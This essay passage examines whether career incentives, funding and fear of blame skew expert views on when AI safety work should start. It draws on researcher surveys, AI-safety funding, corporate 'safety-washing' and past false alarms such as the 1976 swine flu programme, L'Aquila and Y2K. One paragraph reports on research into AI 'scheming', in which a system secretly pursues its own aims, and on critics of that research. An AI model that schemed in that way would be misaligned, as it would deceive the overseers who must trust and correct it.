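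The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they alone could have produced much of the pattern. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field also noticed that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could take as proof that knowing less about the field makes people more worried.

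Field also gave each participant a short text to read, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI with no mention of AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. A longer conversation may do more. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that the interviews with Gates lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Five or six months later, 51% of participants said that their interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said that it had led them to do anything new at work. If unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle, more of those who changed their minds might have changed their work.

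Unfamiliarity may itself result from career incentives. Researchers have little time to read outside their speciality, and they will probably spend it on subjects that help them publish. A stigma on general AI could therefore produce sincere scepticism, because most researchers would never have come across the best counterarguments.

### What would tell these explanations apart?

If researchers call safety work premature to protect their reputations, they should say it less often when nobody can identify them. Sincere sceptics should give the same answer in public and in private. If researchers say it because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, teaching those arguments to a random group of them should change even their anonymous answers. If the sceptics know more about how hard AI is, their forecasts should be more accurate than those of colleagues who know less.

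Researchers' private answers suggest that much of the scepticism is sincere. Field collected no personal information, and 42% of his respondents still said that AGI was too far away to worry about. Gates's interviewees spoke to one person, and 83 of the 97 agreed to let the project publish anonymised transcripts, yet many gave very distant dates. Fear of embarrassment cannot easily explain opinions that nobody will trace back to the researchers, although years among colleagues who look down on the subject may have shaped those opinions.

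Neither Gates nor Field asked a comparable group to answer publicly, so they could not measure how much reputation affected the answers. Caviola and colleagues compared public and anonymous warnings, but their participants were laypeople imagining a virus. No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to say, either anonymously or under their own names, whether safety work is premature.

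Such a study would be simple to design but hard to carry out. If about 42% of researchers call the work premature in private, 200 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 14 percentage points, but detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 in each group. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and at that rate the larger sample would require inviting about 30,000 AI experts. Many of those who most feared for their reputations would probably refuse to answer under their own names.

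## What rewards experts for saying that the work must start now?

Career incentives can also push experts towards alarm. Saying that AI safety work must start now may win a researcher a grant, a job or a newspaper interview, and the researcher will keep those benefits whatever happens later. The researcher would get credit for a correct warning only after the disaster.

For the expert in the earlier example, who cared only about reputation, an immediate reward r for warning lowers the threshold to

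(f + h − r) / (f + h + g + m).

With f + h at 3 and g + m at 7, as before, the threshold falls from 30% to 20% if r is 1 and to 10% if r is 2. At 2.9 it reaches 1%, which was the right threshold for the country. At 3 the expert warns of every danger, even those with no chance of being real. A reward for alarm can improve advice by offsetting the fear of a false alarm, but a slightly larger reward makes the advice worthless. Nobody has measured r for real AI experts, though there is some evidence about the money and standing that would make it up.

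### How much money is there in AI safety?

In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that advocates of work on AI risk get far more resources than sceptics do. He made the claim in parentheses and gave no figures.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about how the field trains, funds and judges its researchers, describes a few rewards for experts who say the work must start now. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most safety organisations depend on donors who already worry about AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good.

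An organisation that depends on such grants would have trouble raising next year's budget if it said the work could wait until 2050. Donors have little reason to pay anyone to argue that the work can wait, because a donor who thinks safety work is premature will spend the money on something else. Hanson is probably right about who has the resources among people paid to think about AI risk.

But sceptics don't need grants for being sceptical, because most of them earn their living by building or studying AI, which has far more money than AI safety. According to the same article, the computing to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation's grants since January 2024 total roughly the same amount.

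Hanson also suspected that his views were close to those of most people who had considered entering the subject and then found better things to do. Their absence would distort the debate even if nobody cared about money. Suppose 1,000 researchers look into AI risk and 100 of them come away worried. If half of the worried researchers write about it, but only 2% of the others do, readers will hear from 50 worried researchers and 18 unworried ones. Nearly three-quarters of the published opinions will express concern, though only one researcher in ten is worried and everybody has been honest. The example doesn't show which group is right.

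### Wouldn't they earn more by building AI?

People often answer the charge that safety researchers exaggerate for money by saying that nobody would choose the field to get rich. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. This comparison overstates how much pay researchers give up to work on safety, because AI companies hire safety researchers too. Still, someone with the skills for safety work could usually earn at least as much by making AI more capable, without having to persuade anybody that it is dangerous.

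The reply applies best to people who entered the field early. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". In 2005, almost any other field offered better prospects of money or prestige.

The option of earning a software engineer's salary matters less to people who are already established in AI safety. If the head of a safety charity comes to think the work is premature, they have to tell the donors, let the staff go and find a job where ten years of contacts and reputation count for less. A good programmer has less to fear, because they can find well-paid work elsewhere and may lose mainly friends and standing. A grantmaker or policy specialist whose whole expertise is AI risk could lose a career.

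The rewards for newcomers have also grown. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants therefore have a reason to show that they share the priorities of the people selecting them.

The most alarming forecasts do not always attract funding, however. One insider complained online that several organisations in and around AI safety could not get money from Open Philanthropy, and doubted that Daniel Kokotajlo could get any for his work, though he is one of the most prominent people arguing that AI may soon take over AI research. This is one frustrated person's account of another organisation's decisions. If it is accurate, a researcher seeking a grant would do better to match the funder's level of concern than to exceed it.

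### What earns respect inside the field?

AI safety researchers have built much of their field's system for training, publishing and hiring, and it relies heavily on personal trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he knows. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, admits people only after they have gained significant trust from existing members. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, and suggest posting good alignment work on LessWrong, a related discussion site. A newcomer who thought most of this work was premature would have to win the trust of the people doing it.

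Belief in urgency also gives researchers a reason to avoid outside review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, pointed out that someone who expects general AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a result. Both complaints are reasonable, and machine-learning researchers of every kind now rely on unreviewed papers. But reviewers from outside the community are the most likely to notice that a paper has overstated the danger.

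Some researchers think this has already happened in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. In a paper described by Transformer, they compare these studies to the ape-language research of about 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language in apes saw more of it than was there. They note that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers reporting rogue behaviour, and that its members had already argued that general AI could come soon. The critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments, so they are not recommending delay. The bias they describe is also one of sincere people seeing what they expect to see, which would happen without any grants.

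Money has a clearer effect on which safety work people do than on when they say it should start. Many young researchers now study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics had taken up the label partly because students needed advisers and funders needed researchers to support. These examples show that researchers follow money and status when choosing between safety topics, but not that they would have called for delay without those rewards.

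Credit for being early is another reward. People who enter a field while it is small can choose its questions, and later researchers have to read their work. Many of today's prominent safety researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings influenced their decision to join the field. An ambitious academic could reasonably hope for similar influence from founding a new speciality, and would need to argue that the world needs it now. Entering early looks better in hindsight than it did at the time, since the early researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade.

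### Do researchers gain from predicting that AI is close?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay that called short AI timelines a scam. She was writing about forecasts, but the forecast that AI will arrive soon is one of the main reasons people give for starting safety work at once.

Taylor began with an AI organisation that expected general AI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help somebody build general AI sooner. A colleague told her this was a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. She argued that leaders who promise quick results raise more money. Henry Markram, who founded the Human Brain Project, predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union but did not produce the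 simulation.

Fear of a rival can raise money too. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project alarmed American researchers and officials in the 1980s. Taylor quoted a 1992 New York Times report in which some American computer scientists privately admitted that their colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat in order to get more government support. This is her best example of alarm bringing in money, but the money went to building AI, not to making it safe.

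She also argued that AI researchers punish people who doubt them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a paper for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", that the field's methods could not reproduce some basic features of human thought. Herbert Simon called the paper garbage and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, recalled that colleagues working on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public.

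Taylor saw something similar in 2018, when AI researchers criticised the psychologist Gary Marcus for pointing out the limits of deep learning without offering an alternative. She reasoned that if only people with their own plan for general AI may criticise existing plans, nobody is left to say that all the plans will fail. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, replied that he agreed with much of her essay but that she had left out context. She added a note saying so.

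Readers on LessWrong raised a more serious objection. One said that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay to prove a bias towards long timelines. Another pointed out that most AI researchers in 2019 thought general AI was far away, and that those who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared that hype would cause another. A third noted that a researcher could get nearly all the benefits of optimism by promising useful specialised programs while calling general AI unrealistic.

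The Dreyfus episode fits their argument at least as well as Taylor's. Dreyfus's colleagues shunned him for doubting that human-level AI was near. Shane Legg remembers that forty years later, people thought you were a crank if you suggested it might be near. The field seems to have punished whoever disagreed with the prevailing opinion, so we can't tell from the episode which way the pressure ran in 2019. The safety community did not treat Taylor the way AI researchers in the 1960s had treated Dreyfus. Several readers praised her essay when LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2019, though others recommended leaving it out.

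Taylor thought that most of these people were deceiving themselves, not consciously lying, and several readers objected that "scam" was the wrong word for self-deception. She wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. Her charge of bias therefore depended on her judgment of the technology. That judgment has aged badly, because people with the motives she described were closer to the truth than many of their critics. Six years later, a reader who had herself been too pessimistic about AI's practical effects wrote that the people promoting it in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives.

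### When does it pay to exaggerate?

Experts sometimes benefit from herding, but some kinds of competition reward them for disagreeing with each other. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes a contest among many forecasters in which only the most accurate wins.

All the forecasters start from the same public estimate, and each also has some private evidence. An honest forecast averages the two, weighting each by its precision. In a contest, though, most forecasts fall near the public estimate, so anyone who wins there shares the prize with many others. Moving slightly further from the public estimate barely lowers a forecaster's chance of being right, because that chance is nearly flat around the honest forecast, but it immediately reduces the number of people to share with. Every forecaster therefore gives private evidence too much weight.

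Let k be the precision of the private evidence divided by the precision of the public estimate. An honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of k / (1 + k). When everyone in the contest is responding to everyone else, the weight is (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2, which is always larger. The table applies these formulas to an invented case where the public estimate is that human-level AI is 40 years away and one expert's private evidence suggests 10.

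| Precision of the private evidence | Honest forecast | Forecast in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the public estimate's | 37.3 years | 31.9 years |
| Equal to it | 25.0 years | 21.5 years |
| Ten times as great | 12.7 years | 12.5 years |

Experts with weak evidence exaggerate the most. In the top row, the contest triples the distance between the expert's forecast and the public estimate, but in the bottom row, it barely changes that distance. This is worrying for AI timelines, where few people know much that others don't.

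But the same incentive can also push forecasts later. An expert whose equally precise evidence pointed to 70 years would honestly forecast 55 but say 58.5 in the contest. Press coverage of AI seems to work similarly. *AI 2027* got so much attention that US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it, and journalists also quoted Marcus dismissing it as fiction. An expert who expects human-level AI in about 25 years, give or take a decade, is less likely to get a call from a reporter.

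Real publicity may encourage exaggeration even more than the model suggests. In the model, a forecaster has to be right to win, which limits how far anyone will stray from the evidence. But newspapers will publish a striking forecast for 2045 long before anyone can check it, so the forecaster gets publicity whether or not the forecast is right.

Exaggeration also depends on how the audience rewards experts. In the same paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse experts who want to be thought well informed but are not competing for a prize. If the audience takes their forecasts as honest, these experts do best by moving towards the public estimate, because large errors make them look ignorant. The paper finds that stock analysts' earnings forecasts look more like exaggeration than like this move towards the public estimate. But companies publish their earnings every few months, and nobody has a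 comparable record of how accurate forecasts about general AI have been.

Career stage might also matter. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled managers who want to be seen as fast learners. Early on, these managers exaggerate their own information, but eventually they become too conservative and won't change their investments in response to new information. If AI experts behaved the same way, newcomers would take the boldest positions on both sides, while senior experts would keep defending what they said years ago.

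Data on economic forecasters don't clearly support this. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* found the reverse, that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. His sample covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models whose predictions appeared in Business Week between 1971 and 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a different survey and contradicted Lamont's finding, though Stark thought a difference in how the two surveys worked might explain both results.

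Prendergast and Stole's model predicts that Hinton and Bengio would have kept their old views in 2023. Lamont's finding fits their change of mind better, since famous people can safely take radical positions. But Hinton and Bengio may just have responded to new evidence.

### Do warnings serve AI companies?

A company can gain from warnings in ways that an individual researcher cannot. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", saying that their leaders warn that the systems they are building could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them first. Such a warning also advertises the product, because a system that could endanger the world must be very powerful. Other critics think companies want to frighten governments into passing rules that would hold back their competitors.

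David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made that second charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why people should be afraid of AI. Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies. The following month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation when Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for spying. He said the aim was to regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta released models of that kind, so such regulation could have hurt it.

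Amodei's answer addresses start-ups better than it addresses large rivals. A rule requiring expensive safety testing adds the least cost for a company that already does such testing, and Anthropic does a lot. Anthropic could therefore profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, and the rule could be good whether or not the company profits.

OpenAI seems to have disliked frightening findings from its own researchers, which it should have welcomed if warnings were mainly advertising. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. A former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

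These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but they are consistent with the charge of safety-washing. A chief executive who says that future AI could be catastrophic makes the company sound important, while a paper showing that its current product deceives users could lose the company customers. Companies therefore have a reason to encourage broad warnings about the future and discourage specific ones about their own systems, even though the specific warnings are more useful for deciding what safety work to do first.

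The commercial motive also explains some proposals better than others. A company that proposes to do safety work now, while it keeps building, gives up little and may attract customers and staff. Anthropic's call in June 2026 for the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI is harder to explain as advertising, since a pause would delay its own products. A cynic could reply that a company near the front loses less from a halt than one trying to catch up, and that calling for an option commits nobody to using it.

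## What happens after a false alarm or a false reassurance?

Nobody can yet say whether the call to start AI safety work now is a false alarm. In other fields, experts have warned of harms that never came or played down harms that did. Those cases show whom people blame afterwards, and research on storm warnings gives some idea of whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning.

### What happened when officials prepared for an epidemic that never came?

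In early 1976, laboratories found swine flu among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Experts believed that a virus of this type had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 other recruits who caught the virus without falling ill. Investigators found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just written in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years and that officials should plan for "an imminent natural disaster". He thought a swine flu pandemic very likely. Most of the other experts who met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on 10 March put the chance between 2% and 20%. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the same book, they kept these numbers to themselves at the meeting and revealed them only when Neustadt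 and Fineberg interviewed them later.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that there would be a major epidemic and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. *Cooper Endorses*, the book's next chapter, points out that a chance of 2 to 20% had become a certainty in five days.

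Fear of blame pushed these officials towards action. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought that no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that a 2 or 5% risk had not justified the spending. CDC staff also foresaw being accused of wasting public money by "crying wolf", but felt that their commitment to preventing disease left them no choice. In the threshold model described earlier, public health officials expect a heavy penalty for a missed warning, while an academic who says nothing about AI may expect almost none.

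The government vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, and no epidemic came. Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials stopped the programme in December. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of vaccine opposition, puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, though later studies disagreed about whether the vaccine was responsible. A New York Times article called the programme a fiasco, and in February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

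Sencer never accepted that he had been wrong. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. Kilbourne also defended his advice in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. These men had reputations to protect, but a simple calculation partly supports them. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 10,000 people whom the vaccine could have saved. Even if the chance of that pandemic was only 2%, the $137 million programme would have prevented 200 deaths on average, at $685,000 each.

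Vaccinating everyone before the virus reappeared is harder to defend. Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's advisory committee, asked at what point officials would stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have prepared the vaccine and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers might spread the virus faster than that. Because vaccine made up $100 million of Sencer's original $134 million estimate, stockpiling would have saved at most about a quarter of the money, but it would have prevented the injuries.

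Most AI safety work is more like making a vaccine than giving it to people. An expert can recommend training researchers and designing tests now, and say what evidence would justify more disruptive steps, such as slowing AI development.

### What happened when experts reassured a frightened town?

In early 2009, months of small tremors alarmed people in L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician, claimed he could predict a large earthquake, which seismologists said nobody could do. On 31 March the government's commission on major risks met in the town to assess the danger. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

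The Geological Society of London and the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano quote what the experts and officials had said.

| Speaker | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Franco Barberi | Deputy chair of the commission | There was no reason to think the small tremors were the precursor of a major earthquake |
| Enzo Boschi | President of Italy's geophysics institute | A large earthquake was improbable but not impossible |
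| Bernardo De Bernardinis | Senior official in the Civil Protection Department | Scientists confirmed that there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy |

What Barberi and Boschi said was scientifically sound. *Distributing epistemic and practical risks*, a study of how scientists communicate about earthquakes, agrees that nobody could have predicted a large earthquake from the tremors. But that did not show that the town was safe, which is what De Bernardinis told people. His explanation was also wrong, since small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap implicated De Bernardinis's boss, Guido Bertolaso, in planting the idea and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

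Victims' relatives said that such reassurances had persuaded people to stay indoors, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. Prosecutors charged seven members of the commission with manslaughter, accusing them of misleading the public about the risk, not of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. Physics World reported that the judge condemned their "uncritical" participation in a "media operation".

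On appeal in November 2014, judges cleared six of the seven defendants and gave De Bernardinis a two-year suspended sentence (Mackinnon, 2014). They held him responsible for 13 deaths but acquitted him over 16 others (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, 2014). A year later, Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

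The courts eventually punished only the man who had told people there was no danger. But the case took about five years, and a scientist who watched it might well decide to say nothing the next time a town asked for advice. Experts can face serious consequences for a false reassurance if they gave it publicly and survivors can take them to court.

The commission met again on the afternoon of the earthquake. According to its minutes, which the Italian Chamber of Deputies quotes, the area was among the most dangerous in Italy and a strong earthquake was "to be expected", though not at any particular time. This doesn't contradict what Barberi and Boschi had said a week earlier. A town can need stronger buildings even if nobody has reason to think an earthquake will come this week. Similarly, a forecast that human-level AI is not imminent doesn't mean there is no need to prepare for it.

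### Was the millennium bug a false alarm?

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. In "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article in the trade newspaper Computerworld, the consultant Peter de Jager warned that his profession had created a catastrophe. The economist Edward Yardeni later put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

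People still disagree about why the Y2K bug did so little damage. A US Senate committee called its final report "Crisis Averted". Critics such as the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that prepared much less fared about as well as those that spent heavily. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on computers, or benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

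The Y2K faults were real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, but they couldn't learn from this how much damage all the faults would do together, or whether people could repair most of them cheaply after they appeared. Yardeni's forecast allowed a 30% chance of no recession, so the absence of one doesn't refute it. But the lack of serious trouble, even in poorly prepared countries, suggests that his 70% estimate for a recession was much too high.

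Hanson's advice for AI is close to waiting for programs to fail and then fixing them. With Y2K, that would probably have worked for a wrong date on an invoice, but it would have been a bad plan for a hospital or power station. AI safety tests could lead to a similar dispute over whether the work was needed, because researchers who find and correct a fault before release won't know how much harm it would have done. Y2K had a fixed deadline, so everyone knew when to look for the damage, but AI has no such date.

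### Do climate scientists play down the danger?

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", preferring less alarming estimates to more alarming ones, though critics often accuse them of exaggerating. The paper reviews studies that compared earlier projections with what happened and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes, including the rise in sea level. It also examines predictions about the loss of Arctic ozone and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint so highly that they distrust dramatic results even when the evidence supports them.

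Sea-level projections show how false reassurance can happen. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand them well enough to model them. The panel disclosed this omission, but a hurried reader might easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

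In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen partly blamed career concerns for scientists' reluctance to give warnings. He recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, colleagues treated the researchers who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Hansen thought that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about staying silent too long because the embarrassment of a false alarm would come sooner. He also showed how a modest start could mislead people. If melting ice sheets raised the sea by 1 centimetre in one decade and the amount doubled every decade, the total would reach about 5 metres after nine decades. He could not show that the doubling would happen, and that kind of uncertainty makes other scientists cautious.

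Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have also sometimes predicted too much change. In 1990 the UN panel's best estimate was that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, but actual warming was closer to 0.2°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for emissions and other climate influences that differed from what the projections had assumed. They found no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little warming.

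If climate scientists do lean towards reassurance, the evidence for it is better on ice sheets, which they found hard to model, than on temperature. Even with ice sheets, scientists may leave out a process that nobody can model because of ordinary scientific standards, not fear for their careers. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* (Butler, 2024) makes the stronger claim that only the most secure scientists have consistently been able to call for truly fundamental changes, but offers little evidence for it. Forecasting advanced AI is more like forecasting ice sheets than temperature, because researchers have no tested model of what such systems would do. An expert who mentions only the dangers that researchers can already measure may therefore leave out the largest ones without meaning to reassure anybody.

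### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence because forecasters issue many of them and can soon check whether a tornado came. In the United States, about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

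After allowing for other differences, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties just by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would offset the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

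Their study counted casualties and did not ask people why they had stayed put. Some areas may have more false alarms because their storms are harder to forecast, and those storms may also be harder to escape. Later researchers therefore asked people about their behaviour. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms, although people's impressions of how common false alarms were did not match the record. If people don't know roughly how common false alarms are, it is hard to see how the alarms could make them complacent, unless experience affects them without their noticing.

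JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Similarly, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that earlier false alarms had little influence on people's decisions to evacuate for hurricanes in South Carolina.

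Surveys depend on people remembering or predicting their own behaviour accurately, and most people would rather say that they take warnings seriously. Casualty records avoid that problem but don't show why people acted as they did. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's experiment with winter weather forecasts measured both trust and behaviour. Participants trusted and followed the forecasts less when there were many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number made no significant difference. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can make later warnings less effective, but that people do not usually stop listening after one or two.

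These findings apply only loosely to AI. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and the same agency issues the next one. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, and most have no expiry date, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for them. A listener who decides that "they" have been wrong before may be blaming one expert for another's forecast.

### Could early warnings about AI backfire?

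Hanson fears that false alarms have already begun to make people dismiss later warnings. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and have been wrong every time. When someone new says it, people assume it is one of the fans who always say so. He thinks the world may therefore wait too long if the right time does come, and he expects the same to happen with AI risk.

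Hanson does not object to every early warning. He argued that an engineer can say a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and should be replaced, and will not lose credibility if it holds, but that an engineer who says the pipe will break soon is usually wrong. His interviewers replied that most people in AI safety claim only a small chance of something terrible. Hanson answered that a hundred experts could keep to that message, but a hundred thousand fans could not.

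Hanson's own example of responsible warning, by computer security experts, is less encouraging than he intended. He says these experts describe the dangers with about the right degree of caution, but most firms ignore them because of more immediate business concerns. The experts have kept their credibility but achieved little. Hanson acknowledged that the crowd worried about AI had helped bring in money, attention and effort, which a hundred cautious experts might never have managed.

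Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, expressed a similar fear from inside the movement in 2023. Famous scientists and company heads had just signed statements about extinction, and political leaders had begun to respond. He worried that this had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. In that case, people in 2028 would have seen AI's benefits and some moderate harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the worst danger was approaching.

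Ó hÉigeartaigh compared this to the fate of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that many people remember as a failed prophecy. According to Butler, the study warned that human wellbeing would decline markedly within a century if existing trends continued. That century doesn't end until 2072, which shows that a warning can come to be seen as a false alarm decades before anyone can check it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh advised people to say plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade, but that some choices have to be made now. He also advised against antagonising researchers who work on AI's present harms, since they might end up looking right. One reader objected that AI would still be doing impressive things in ten years, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it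 plausible or even likely. Another reader, however, expected people who benefited from apparently harmless AI to become less willing to believe in the risk.

Three years later, the first reader seems closer to right, because AI has become much more capable and more people discuss its dangers. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was worried about 2028 and beyond, and he could still be proved right if AI systems remain useful and well behaved for a long time.

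### How many false alarms are worth raising?

Katja Grace rejects the idea that people who warn of a danger should get only one chance. She thinks the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how bad responding to a warning is compared with the harm. If losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. People have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, and she says she knows of nobody who did.

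One reader replied that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes. Losing the flock may be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as giving a needless warning, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours as running up the hill needlessly. The shepherd will want to call them whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while they will want to come only when it is above 10%. If he calls too often, they will sensibly stop coming, and he will lose his flock.

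Stating the odds would solve part of this problem. Suppose that out of every ten warnings the shepherd gives, nine come when the chance of a wolf is 2% and one when it is 50%, and he shouts the same word each time. The average chance of a wolf is 6.8%, so the neighbours should ignore all ten. If he also shouts the percentage, they can stay at home for the 2% warnings and come for the 50% one. This works only if they believe his numbers, and a shepherd who cares only about his sheep has a reason to shout "50%" every time.

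The costs of precautions against AI also fall unevenly. A company that delays a product loses sales, while the safety researcher who calls for the delay does not. Most of the people the delay might protect are not the company's customers or shareholders. The company and the researcher can agree about the size of the risk and still disagree about whether it justifies a delay. Early safety research should cause less resentment than slowing AI development, because much of its funding comes from donors who already want it done.

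### Were the warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos false alarms?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version of it. The company said that people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or preventing others from checking its work. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

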